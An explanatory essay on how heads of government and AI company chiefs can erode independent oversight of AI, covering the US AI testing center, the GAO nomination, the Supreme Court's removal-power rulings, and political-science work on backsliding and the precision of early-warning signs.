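# Early-warning signs that leaders are weakening independent oversight of AI

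## Who checks the leaders who control AI

On November 8, 2026, the Associated Press reported that officials at the US government's center for testing new AI models had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously. Critics worry that the center will alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

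The episode is an example of a general problem. A few people have great power over AI. Heads of government decide how the state uses it, including in the military, intelligence, surveillance and policing, and they direct many of the officials who regulate it. The chief executives of AI companies decide what their firms build, how they test it and when they release it. Legislators, judges, inspectors, regulators, company directors and outside testers have the job of checking those decisions. They can lose the ability to do so suddenly, through a new law or a mass dismissal, or slowly, through steps that each look minor, such as an empty post or a missing report. Research on early-warning signs tries to establish which of these steps tend to come before something worse, and how reliable they are as warnings.

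### Leaders, overseers and independence

Here, a leader is a head of government or the chief executive of an AI company. An overseer is a body or official with a duty to examine, limit or reverse what a leader does. Oversight is independent when the leader cannot freely dismiss, defund or instruct the overseer, or withhold information from it. Independence is a matter of degree, because nearly every overseer depends on somebody for its budget and appointments. For example, a president who may dismiss an official only for neglect of duty still has some power over that official.

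An overseer needs authority, information, resources and security of tenure. An accountant who audits a sports club's books each year, for example, needs the authority to refuse to approve the accounts, or the members get an opinion that the club's chair can ignore. The accountant also needs to see the bank statements and invoices themselves, because the chair's summary is only enough to check the arithmetic. The main resource is time. On a day's pay instead of a week's, the accountant looks at twenty receipts out of two thousand. Security of tenure means that the chair cannot replace the accountant when the accountant asks about a missing invoice. Its loss is the hardest to see from outside, because the audit still arrives on time and outsiders don't know which questions were never asked.

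The US federal government has such an auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts a president's ability to withhold money that Congress has approved, and GAO's head, the comptroller general, can sue to force its release. GAO has found 12 violations of that act by the Trump administration's budget office, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog* (2026). GAO's access to information is in dispute. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, said at a November 2026 hearing that the budget office refuses to cooperate with GAO's audits, according to FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*. The comptroller general is hard to remove. The term is 15 years, and Congress can end it early only for specific reasons, either by impeachment or by a joint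 resolution that the president signs. Congress has never done this, former comptroller general David Walker says in Marketplace's *Here's why you should care who leads the Government Accountability Office* (2026).

Strong tenure protects whoever holds the post, so the choice of person matters more. On November 16, 2026, President Trump nominated Eric Ueland to lead GAO. Ueland is a deputy to budget director Russell Vought, who has said that GAO should not exist. RedState's *Schumer Melts Down After Trump Ignores Democrats, Makes Long-Awaited Move* (2026) defends the nomination on the grounds that federal law gives the president the appointment. A ten-member congressional commission recommends at least three names, and the statute does not explicitly require the parties to agree on them. The commission's six Republicans sent three. Walker and his successor Gene Dodaro reply that the law requires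 the commission to draw up the list jointly, and that it has done so for every appointment since 1980. Senator James Lankford, a Republican, thought the White House had followed the letter of the law, but he was not "completely sure" about its spirit. Ueland has promised not to be a "lackey" for anybody.

A Senate committee approved Ueland's nomination 8 to 7 on December 1, and it now awaits a vote in the full Senate. *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026) reports that one Republican, Thom Tillis, is keeping it out of a group vote on nominees. The most telling objection came from 540 former GAO employees, in a letter quoted in FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*. They warned that if one party regards the leadership as partisan, the staff could keep doing rigorous work and still lose the credibility that makes it useful.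 That could happen whichever reading of the statute is right, and even if Ueland is scrupulously fair.

American judges disagree about whether officials in the executive branch should have protected tenure. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not stop a president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Until then, members had for-cause protection, which allowed dismissal only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty. The majority reasoned that the Constitution vests executive power in one person, so the president must be able to hold anyone who uses that power accountable by removing them. The dissenters pointed to independent commissions going back to 1887. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that presidents can now probably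 dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, keep their protection under a separate ruling from the same day.

The ruling rests on constitutional text and history, but it also involves a trade-off that affects all independent oversight. If a president cannot dismiss an official, voters cannot get that official removed by electing a new president. People who accept the majority's argument can still agree that the commissions are less independent than they were in May 2026, because a lawful dismissal can still make an overseer less independent.

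### The overseers in December 2026

Oversight of AI covers two kinds of leaders. Heads of government control the state's own use of AI and the agencies that regulate AI companies, while chief executives control their companies' models. Because those agencies help oversee the companies, a president who weakens an AI testing agency also weakens a check on chief executives, intentionally or not.

Three sets of institutions check the US president, both on the government's use of AI and on its treatment of regulators:

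- Inspectors general audit and investigate federal departments from within. CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, from an advocacy group, counts more than half of the 38 presidentially appointed posts as vacant at the end of 2025.
- Congress passes laws, sets budgets and can compel testimony, and GAO, under an acting head since December 30, 2025, audits for it. Democrats take over both chambers on January 3, 2027, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, note.
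- Courts can declare a leader's act unlawful once somebody sues, though they do not always undo it. Government Executive (2025) reported that a judge found Trump's dismissal of 17 inspectors general illegal and still declined to reinstate those who had sued.

Public bodies check the companies from outside:

- The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the testing center in the Associated Press story, evaluates models for the US government. It has had only an acting director since the summer.
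- US states pass their own AI laws and can sue companies. In December 2025 the White House issued an order to combat state-level AI regulation, as Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, recalls.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine their providers.
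- The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests advanced models on about eight times CAISSI's budget.

Other overseers sit inside the companies or work there by consent:

- Company boards appoint the chief executive and can dismiss that person.
- Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the directors of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.
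- The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of the company that makes ChatGPT.
- Embedded evaluators are outside researchers, from the nonprofit METR among others, who examine models and safety work from inside Anthropic and OpenAI on terms agreed with each company.

Another oversight body is planned but does not yet exist. At the end of September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord with Trump, who called it morally binding. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news article, the companies have promised to set up internal control teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee will judge whether they keep to the accord, and they want it to meet by January 31, 2027. Its independence will depend on who picks the members and who can remove them.

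CAISSI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It took its present name in 2026, the year Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of AI (The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term*, 2026). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Commerce Department. By the definition above it has little independence, although the Associated Press calls it an independent division of the department.

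The center has little authority because it works through voluntary agreements, which by May 2026 covered Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It therefore depends on those companies for much of its information. Its budget is $10 million a year. One director lost the job within days in April, and the successor left after about three months, when NIST's director took over on an acting basis, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also gives the center a promotional job. It is industry's "primary point of contact" in government, and it represents US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Hatheway accepts that the center's security evaluations may be rigorous, but argues that reviewing a model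 without any consequence is not meaningful oversight. On this view, the informal line to the White House changed practice more than law. The president's staff already had power over the center, and the request suggests that they had begun to use it more directly.

### Horizontal, diagonal and vertical accountability

Political scientists sort the checks on a government by where they come from. Horizontal accountability comes from other state bodies, such as courts, legislatures and inspectors. Diagonal accountability comes from the press and civil society. Vertical accountability comes from voters and parties, through elections.

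CAISI's recent history shows how horizontal, diagonal and vertical accountability work together. In August 2026 Congress started asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, a horizontal check. (The center still issues general guidance, and NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft about evaluating how much AI helps its users.) In November journalists reported the White House's request, a diagonal check that depended on two people willing to talk. The same month voters gave Democrats both chambers of Congress, a vertical check that will strengthen the horizontal kind, because the new majorities can issue subpoenas and several of their members have already announced AI investigations. But the outgoing Senate majority keeps its votes for two months, and it is using them to confirm as many of the president's nominees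 as it can. If the Senate confirms Ueland, the term would run until about 2041, past at least three presidential elections.

The scheme fits companies less well. A board or a trust does roughly what a court or legislature does for a state, and reporters, former employees and outside researchers provide a diagonal check, much as they do for governments. But the public doesn't vote on who runs an AI company. Shareholders make that choice, together with a trust at Anthropic and a foundation at OpenAI. The public therefore has to rely mostly on the state to hold a chief executive accountable, and it has little power to do so if the state's own overseers are weak.

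### Why AI makes the checking harder

The people under scrutiny have much of the technical knowledge that an overseer of AI needs. Hatheway reports that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Even respected outside testers depend on the firms. METR receives computing credits and early access to models from the laboratories it evaluates, while researchers without such a relationship often cannot get full access.

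Secrecy hinders oversight of government AI. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from a research group that studies the concentration of power, points out that the state will use its strongest AI systems in military, intelligence, surveillance and police work, much of which is classified. Claude was reportedly used in the US raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to help choose targets during the fighting with Iran. Legislatures often lack the access and expertise to examine such uses. Companies cannot easily examine them either, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any of the data. If AI systems replace officials and soldiers, fewer people will be able to refuse an unlawful order.

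Forethought also sees an opportunity to audit AI systems more thoroughly than human staff can be audited. AI systems automatically create records of what they do, and other systems could scan those records for suspicious behavior. In principle this would make an inspector's audits more thorough, but only if the inspector could get the records. Forethought therefore proposes a legal duty to log government use of AI and more capacity for GAO to audit AI in national security work. The next comptroller general would be responsible for those audits.

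## When weakening a check counts as erosion

Governments often merge, trim and rearrange their oversight bodies for good reasons, so the definition of erosion needs to be one that people can apply whether or not they like the government. Here, a change counts as erosion if it leaves an overseer less able to check a leader, with no equally independent replacement. This applies regardless of motive or legality, so a president can erode oversight while sincerely trying to save money and acting within the law.

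Deregulation changes the rules a leader must follow, while erosion weakens other people's ability to find out whether the leader follows them or to do anything about it. A legislature that stops requiring safety tests before AI companies release new models is deregulating. That may be unwise, but the regulator can still enforce the remaining rules. If the legislature keeps the requirement but halves the number of inspectors, it weakens the check. Some changes do both. Repealing a duty to report serious accidents ends an obligation for companies and also takes away the regulator's best source of information.

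Moving a task from one body to another, as when two inspectorates merge, does not erode oversight if the new body has the same powers, access, budget and security of tenure. But a government can abolish the old body immediately and only promise a replacement for next year, which leaves a gap in oversight.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises, perhaps because its officials hope for jobs there. No one has to dismiss officials or change a law, because the regulator still has its powers but is no longer willing to use them. Capture becomes erosion when it also makes the overseer less able to do its job, for example when a chief executive lets outside evaluators see new models only if their last report was favorable.

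Erosion weakens institutions but leaves them in place, so people can argue for years about whether it is happening. A coup is easier to recognize because it suspends institutions all at once, usually with the help of soldiers.

### How political scientists describe it

The political scientist Nancy Bermeo coined the term executive aggrandizement in her 2016 article *On Democratic Backsliding*. *Beyond Democratic Backsliding* (Laebens, 2023) quotes a definition in which "elected executives weaken checks on executive power one by one" through a series of institutional changes that make it harder for the opposition to challenge what the executives want. An elected leader can claim a mandate for each step. Because the steps come separately, each has its own justification, and opponents have to decide each time whether this one is worth fighting.

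*Autocratic Legalism* (2018), by the law and sociology scholar Kim Lane Scheppele, describes the legal side of the same process. In the cases she studies, elected leaders use their mandate to change constitutions and statutes in ways that advance an illiberal agenda, as Viktor Orbán did in Hungary. When a leader's own majority writes the law, a step's legality is weak evidence that it was harmless. Legality still matters, but judging a step also requires asking who made the law and who interprets it.

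Melis Laebens's definition is stricter than Bermeo's. Observers can reasonably disagree about whether a particular reform corrects an institution or subverts it, so Laebens calls leaders aggrandizing only when they weaken both horizontal accountability (to courts, legislatures and inspectors) and vertical accountability (to voters) at about the same time, without suspending democratic institutions. Weakening only one kind of accountability may be "institutional experimentation within democratic bounds".

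To find cases, Laebens used data from V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg in which thousands of experts rate countries' institutions. Laebens searched the years 1989 to 2019 for countries where at least one of five measures of horizontal accountability and at least one of seven measures of vertical accountability had fallen significantly within five years. The horizontal measures include judicial purges, and the vertical ones include the independence of the election authority and harassment of journalists. Laebens counts harassment of journalists as vertical because fair elections need a free press, although other scholars classify it as diagonal accountability.

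After excluding autocracies and new democracies still in transition, Laebens had 33 episodes in which both kinds of checks had measurably weakened. Laebens then read country reports to find the cause of each decline. Ten episodes, nearly a third, did not qualify as executive aggrandizement because the cause was unclear or was not a leader's attempt to gain power. Three cases from other studies brought the final list to 26. The two-part rule also excludes some leaders whom many people would include. For example, Carlos Menem of Argentina extended the presidential term limit and gained influence over judges, but Laebens found too little evidence of an attack on elections.

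Erosion is smaller in scale than executive aggrandizement. It can happen to a single testing center or company board and doesn't require an attack on elections.

### A short test

Four questions help to sort out a disputed change:

- Who gains? If the leader whom the overseer checks ends up freer than before, that points to erosion. Laebens's discarded episodes are a warning to look at what actually happened and not only at the falling score.
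- Does an equally independent body take over the task? It has to exist already, with its own staff and access, and its members need at least the same protection from dismissal.
- Did the people entitled to make the change make it openly? Legislators who debate a bill and vote on it give opponents a chance to object. An unpublished instruction to an agency does not.
- Can it be undone? The next budget can reverse a budget cut, though it takes longer to rebuild a team of specialists who have left. A change to the constitution may last for generations.

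Whether a change counts as erosion depends on who gains from it and whether another check replaces the one weakened. Whether the change was made openly and can be reversed affects how much it should worry people. If these two judgments are confused, people may deny that a lawful change weakened oversight, or assume foul play whenever an overseer is weakened.

### Trump v. Slaughter

This test is hardest to apply when a court has approved the change. For example, supporters and critics of the US Supreme Court's decision on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both claim to be defending democracy.

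The Federal Trade Commission protects consumers and competition. It has five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party. Under the 1914 law that created the agency, a president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He accused them of none of these failings and said their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a district judge ordered the government to let her keep working. An appeals court refused to suspend the order. Both courts relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the 1935 decision in which a unanimous Supreme Court upheld the same protection at the same agency. The Supreme Court suspended the order anyway and took over the case.

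Writing for the six-justice majority in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts rejected the Court's reasoning in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) that the FTC's work was "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", and so not really executive. The commission enforces some 80 statutes, writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies for penalties that can run to billions of dollars. "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it", he concluded. Roberts also relied on the First Congress, which debated in 1789 who could dismiss the heads of the first departments and, on his reading, decided that the Constitution had already given that power to the president.

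The argument that this restores democratic control has five steps:

1. The Constitution gives executive power to one person, the president, whom voters elect.
2. FTC commissioners use executive power when they write binding rules, decide cases and sue companies.
3. Voters can hold the president responsible for how officials use that power only if the president controls those officials.
4. A president who cannot dismiss officials at will does not control them.
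5. A law against dismissing them at will therefore puts executive power beyond the voters' reach, and Congress may not pass one.

It is a serious argument, because if an independent commission makes a terrible decision, the president can truthfully say that the administration didn't make it. Roberts added that independent agencies are still subject to politics, because freedom from the president's control makes them more dependent on Congress. He supported this by citing a 2001 law review article by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and was one of the three dissenters.

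Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent, which Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, disputes most of these steps. The Constitution has no express provision on a president's power to dismiss officials, and Sotomayor reads this silence as leaving the matter to Congress and the president together. On step 4, she argues that presidents already had other ways to control the FTC. They name its chair, can influence its budget, and could always dismiss a commissioner who neglected the job. The FTC's priorities shifted noticeably between the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations while the protection was in force. On step 3, she accepts that officials should be responsive to the president but argues that continuity and impartiality also matter, with impartiality especially important for officials who judge cases.

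The objection most relevant to erosion is that Congress chose this check. It wrote the protection into law, and legislators and more than a dozen presidents then built other agencies on the same model. Striking it down in the voters' name overrides a decision that the voters' representatives made many times. It also changes the bargain after the fact, since Congress gave these agencies wide powers on the understanding that no president would fully control them.

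Roberts replied that a practice does not become constitutional by being popular. In 1983 the court struck down the legislative veto, which had appeared in nearly 300 provisions over 50 years. Roberts also argued that Congress's power would have no limit, because if it could protect FTC commissioners from removal, it could do the same for the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Justice Department. Sotomayor answered that Congress had never done so in more than 90 years under *Humphrey's*.

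The dissenters seem to have the stronger argument on step 4. The record of shifting priorities suggests that a president can steer an agency without being able to dismiss its members at will. But the majority's case doesn't depend on how much control a president needs in practice. If the Constitution gives the president all of the executive power, then a law that takes away even part of it is invalid. The dispute is over whether the executive power in step 1 includes the power to dismiss, a question about the Constitution's meaning that no evidence about agencies can settle.

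### Trump v. Cook

On the same day, the justices decided 5 to 4 that Lisa Cook could stay on the board of the Federal Reserve while a lawsuit over Cook's dismissal continued. In August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency had publicly accused Cook of mortgage fraud, and Trump announced the dismissal within days. No president had tried to dismiss a Fed governor in the bank's 111-year history.

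The law allows the president to dismiss a Federal Reserve governor "for cause" but doesn't list the causes. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the administration argued that courts could not review the president's judgment, and that even if they could, almost any concern about a governor's conduct or competence would be enough. Chief Justice Roberts answered that this would turn protected tenure into at-will employment. Any alleged misstep, past or present, could become a pretext for dismissal, and governors would know that when they voted on interest rates. The Supreme Court required a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties.

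The decision rests on the narrower point that Cook had a right to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, and got none of these. The justices did not decide whether the accusation is true or whether Trump can eventually dismiss Cook for it.

To reconcile this with *Slaughter*, the majority reasoned that the Federal Reserve follows in the tradition of the First Bank of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and which answered to private stockholders, not the president. The administration had not challenged the constitutionality of the Federal Reserve's protection.

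According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the four dissenters disagreed with the majority for different reasons. Justice Clarence Thomas thought that "for cause" requires only a cause, and that if the court had to reach the constitutional question, *Slaughter* should invalidate the Federal Reserve's removal protection too. Justice Samuel Alito, with Justice Neil Gorsuch, objected to deciding so many new questions on an undeveloped record. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a "serious tension" with *Slaughter* that deserved more than a few paragraphs. Sotomayor's dissent in *Slaughter* makes a similar complaint from the other side, arguing that if the founders knew that some government functions need distance from politics, it is hard to see why monetary policy should be the only one.

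### Applying the test to a court's decision

*Slaughter* gives the president more power over the FTC and probably over dozens of similar commissions. It is less clear which leaders become harder to check. The FTC's main job is to check companies, and its legal powers over them have not changed, so the danger there is indirect. A chief executive on good terms with the president may now hope that the president will restrain or replace the investigators. Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority but wrote separately, worried about the opposite problem, that a business out of favor with the White House might fend off one agency and then face several others acting together.

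Ending protected tenure is a clearer threat to oversight of the president at bodies that judge the government itself. The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from civil servants who say the government dismissed them unlawfully. Without protected tenure, its members would be judging the administration of a president who could dismiss them for their rulings. The Supreme Court left open how far its reasoning applies to bodies that mainly decide cases, although in an earlier interim order it had already let Trump keep a board member out of office.

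No equally independent body takes over. The Senate confirms nominees, Congress controls budgets and courts review agencies' decisions, as they did before. Gorsuch would have the courts limit how much lawmaking power Congress can give to agencies. That would leave the president with less power to misuse, but it would not add another overseer.

The ruling does well on openness, since the justices heard the case in public and published their reasons. Deciding what the Constitution requires is also their job. Scheppele's work is a reason to ask as well whether the leader controls the court. Trump appointed three of the six justices in the majority. Still, the court doesn't look captured, because it ruled against him in *Cook* on the same day, with one of those three, Brett Kavanaugh, in the majority.

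The dismissals themselves are more doubtful. Trump dismissed Slaughter 15 months before the ruling, when both the statute and a Supreme Court precedent on the same agency forbade it. The administration argued that an unconstitutional law cannot bind the president, and it correctly predicted the court's ruling. But interim orders kept Slaughter out of office for most of the lawsuit, and by the time of the decision the FTC was down to two commissioners, both Republicans. A president who lost such a case would also have had months without the dismissed officials.

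Undoing the change will be very hard. Congress can't restore the protection by passing another law, so it would take a constitutional amendment or a later court overruling the decision. Congress could take back some of the agencies' powers, but a president would probably veto that, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Gorsuch calls this a "ratchet effect", because a simple majority was enough to give the powers away. *Cook* leaves Congress much freer to strengthen, clarify or abolish the Federal Reserve's protection. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that Kavanaugh wrote that any abolition "must occur through the legislative process".

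So *Slaughter* is erosion where it removes tenure protection from bodies that check a leader. A court did this openly and within its authority, and it will be hard to reverse. The ruling is not executive aggrandizement on Laebens's definition, because by itself it affects only horizontal accountability. But Gorsuch notes that the Federal Election Commission never had a written protection, and that its independence rested on practice "until today". If a president used control of that commission against the opposition, vertical accountability would suffer as well.

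### What this means for an AI regulator

The United States has no federal agency that can license AI models or punish a company for releasing a dangerous one. If Congress creates such an agency, *Slaughter* would almost certainly let the president fire its members at will. According to the Congressional Research Service, an agency exercises executive power when it issues binding rules for private parties, decides cases in-house or sues in the name of the United States. A commission that could fine an AI company or go to court to block a release would do at least one of these things. The exception for the Federal Reserve is unlikely to protect the commission's members, because it depends on a founding-era counterpart, and the founders had nothing like a body that tests AI.

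Congress could instead create a body that only investigates and reports. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist it with its own functions, and the opinion cites an older distinction between the power to sue people and powers of an "investigative and informative nature". An AI inspectorate like this might test models, publish the results and testify to committees, but it could not punish anybody. Its members might keep for-cause protection. It is uncertain whether the inspectorate could force an unwilling company to hand over a model, because a compulsory order against a private company starts to look like enforcement.

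Legislators therefore face a choice between a strong regulator that answers to the president and an independent one that can do little more than investigate. A president who controlled the strong regulator could delay one company's model and approve another's, and the regulator would be unlikely to look closely at the government's own use of AI. Companies could ignore the independent regulator unless Congress, the courts or the public acted on its reports.

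The Congressional Research Service lists several ways Congress can narrow the gap. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees. A law can require a quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present before the commission acts. It can also require a supermajority vote, so that on a commission with members from both parties, at least one member from the other party would have to agree. These rules would make it harder for a president to use an AI commission as a weapon, but they wouldn't stop a president who wanted it idle from dismissing enough members to break the quorum. This is a serious limitation, since the commission is at least as likely to fail by doing too little as by doing too much.

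Legislators could also respond by delegating less power. Any discretion they give an agency in an AI law now also goes to every later president, and it will be hard to take back. They could write more of the safety requirements into the statute, though those rules would go out of date as AI changes. They could also leave more to the states, since *Slaughter* concerns only the federal executive. A state can still give its AI commissioners protected tenure if its own constitution allows it.

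The justices also left open whether the same reasoning applies to lower-ranking officers and career civil servants. For AI, that question may matter as much as the commissioners' tenure, because these are the people who would run the tests and record what they found.

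## What makes an event an early-warning sign

An early-warning sign is an observable event that indicates a higher risk of more serious erosion of oversight, early enough for people to act. Serious erosion follows such events more often than it follows periods without them, but the events need not cause it, and often no further erosion follows. For example, a leader who dismisses an inspector has already eroded oversight at one office, and the dismissal is an early-warning sign if it also indicates a higher risk of worse erosion later.

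### Signs, causes, symptoms and risk factors

Suppose the chair of a sports club eventually replaces its accountant with a relative and spends the members' money freely. One cause is the rule that lets the chair choose the auditor alone, because the plan would have failed under different rules. Low attendance at meetings is a risk factor, because it makes a club easier to take over, though most clubs with low attendance have honest chairs. The early-warning sign comes in March, when the chair asks for all invoices to pass through the chair's office before the accountant sees them. The relative's first favorable audit is a symptom, because by then the members have already lost their check on the chair.

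One event can fall under several of these headings. The request for the invoices, for example, is partly a cause too, since it makes the spending easier to hide. The difference between a cause and a sign matters to anyone deciding what to do, because undoing an event reduces the danger only if the event is at least partly a cause.

Political polarization is a risk factor. Chong and Gradstein (2026), in *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery*, used V-Dem data on 202 countries from 1900 to 2024 and found that polarization rises before democracies collapse. But polarization is a condition that can last for decades, and it doesn't show which overseer is in danger or when. Its effect also seems to depend on what the leader is trying to do. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) surveys mathematical models of backsliding. In models where leaders manipulate elections,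 polarization makes this worse because people with extreme views put up with cheating to get the policies they want. In models where leaders expand the powers of their office, polarization can increase or reduce the risk.

In *Telltale Signs of Democratic Backsliding*, published in Persuasion, the political scientist Javier Corrales separates the conditions for backsliding from the signs that it has begun. The conditions are inequality, insecurity, a political system that can't deal with pressing problems, and a dominant ruling party facing a fragmented opposition. The signs are that the leader fills the courts and law enforcement with loyalists and captures the electoral authorities. By that stage, Corrales writes, backsliding is "almost unstoppable" until at least the next election. The most useful warnings would therefore come after the general conditions appear but before loyalists fill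 the courts.

### How often a warning is right

Lead time is the interval between a sign and the event it warns of. It can vary widely even for the same sign. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May, but in 1956 the Soviet Union prepared its attack on Hungary within days. An earlier sign gives people more time to respond, but it gives the leader more time to change course, so very early signs tend to be less certain.

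A warning's usefulness also depends on the base rate, the number of false alarms, and precision. The base rate is how often the event happens in a given period, with or without warning signs. A false alarm is a sign after which the event doesn't happen. Precision is the share of warnings that turn out to be right.

The following example is illustrative. Suppose that democratic breakdown has a 4 percent chance of happening in any two-year period, and that the sign is a deep cut to the national auditor's budget. Such a cut comes before 80 percent of breakdowns, and it also happens in 10 percent of quiet periods. In 1,000 two-year periods, the results would look like this:

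| | Breakdown follows | No breakdown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget cut | 32 | 96 | 128 |
| No budget cut | 8 | 864 | 872 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Only 32 of the 128 warnings are right, a precision of 25 percent, even though the sign precedes 80 percent of breakdowns. Quiet periods outnumber breakdowns by 24 to 1, so false alarms in even a small share of them make up most of the warnings. A cut is still informative. It raises the estimated risk from 4 percent to 25 percent, and its absence lowers the risk to under 1 percent.

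Precision depends heavily on how common the sign is in quiet times. If governments cut the auditor's budget in 30 percent of quiet periods, there would be 288 false alarms alongside the same 32 correct warnings, and precision would fall to 10 percent. This is why a list of past disasters can't show how good a sign is. Corrales names eight countries, from Belarus in 1994 to Brazil in 2018, where backsliding began after an illiberal president won by 10 points or more. Those cases help fill in the left-hand column of the table, but to fill in the middle column, somebody would also have to count the illiberal presidents who won by that much without backsliding following.

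Additional signs help if they are independent. Suppose the government also leaves inspectors' posts empty, and that this too happens before 80 percent of breakdowns and in 10 percent of quiet periods, whether or not there is a budget cut. Both signs would then appear in 25.6 of the 40 periods that end in breakdown and 9.6 of the 960 quiet ones. When both appear, the risk of breakdown is 25.6 out of 35.2, or about 73 percent. But anyone who waits for both signs will miss more than a third of breakdowns.

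The two signs, a budget cut and empty posts, may share a cause. A recession could force a government to cut the auditor's budget and freeze hiring at the same time, without any intent to weaken the auditor's independence. If half of the quiet periods with a budget cut also had empty posts, the risk after seeing both would be only about 35 percent. If the two always came together, seeing both would mean no more than seeing one. Ten news stories about a single cost-cutting drive may therefore amount to one piece of evidence.

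How precise a warning needs to be depends on how burdensome the response is. If a response is sure to prevent the threatened harm, it is worth making whenever its burden is smaller than that harm multiplied by the warning's precision. Asking for a document takes a legislator an afternoon, so a precision of 10 percent is enough. A general strike would need much better evidence. Raising an alarm can also do harm. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) describes how opposition parties in Venezuela denounced the 2004 referendum on removing Hugo Chávez as fraudulent, then struggled to persuade their own supporters to vote in local elections the same year.

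### Why early moves are ambiguous

In 2010 Turkey's government held a referendum on a single package of 26 constitutional amendments. Most were uncontroversial reforms, such as collective bargaining for civil servants. Several others made it possible for the government to pack the judiciary with loyalists, which it denied wanting to do. Many democrats who wanted the reforms voted for the package under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". These voters judged each amendment separately, while opponents considered the package alongside the government's earlier appointments and rhetoric.

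Somer and McCoy call this problem "regime uncertainty." People who want to defend democracy can't agree on whether they are looking at ordinary policy or a threat to the system. The size of a change is a poor guide. They point out that Brexit was a larger disruption than the Turkish referendum appeared to be, but posed no imminent threat to British democracy.

Formal models explain why the uncertainty is so hard to remove. Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2025), in *A Wolf in Sheep’s Clothing*, study a government that proposes an institutional reform while voters are unsure of its intentions. As Grillo and colleagues describe an earlier version of the model, the government is one of two types. An "ideologue" wants power only to carry out an ambitious policy. A "closet autocrat" wants the same policy but also wants power for its own sake. The game has three steps:

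1. The government, which alone knows its type, chooses how large a reform to propose. A larger reform gives it more power to change policy.
2. Voters see the size of the reform and decide whether to keep the government. They want some policy change, but they suffer if a closet autocrat gets wide powers, and that harm grows with the square of the reform's size, so a reform twice as large does four times the damage.
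3. If the government survives, it uses its new powers.

Voters accept reforms up to a certain size. That limit is lower when closet autocrats are common and higher when voters badly want change. A closet autocrat goes up to the limit but no further, because exceeding it would mean losing office. An ideologue also goes up to the limit, because more power lets it enact more of its policy. In this outcome both types propose the same reform, so voters learn nothing from it. If one government in ten is a closet autocrat, the chance that a given government is one is still one in ten after the reform. In terms of the worked example, the sign is as common in harmless cases as in dangerous ones, so its precision is no better than the base rate.

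Voters can sometimes avoid this by setting a limit so strict that a closet autocrat won't respect it, but that limit also stops honest reformers from delivering the changes voters wanted. Chiopris and colleagues conclude that citizens who firmly oppose authoritarianism can still enable it, and a survey experiment in Poland supported their model.

In a talk covered in The Stanford Daily's *‘Voters would not knowingly support an autocrat,’ professor says*, Nalepa distinguished closet autocrats from other leaders who make big changes. Only the closet autocrat goes on to abuse those changes to gain more power. How a leader uses a new power is therefore better evidence than the request for it, but it comes later. An observer who waits for it gets a more precise sign with less lead time.

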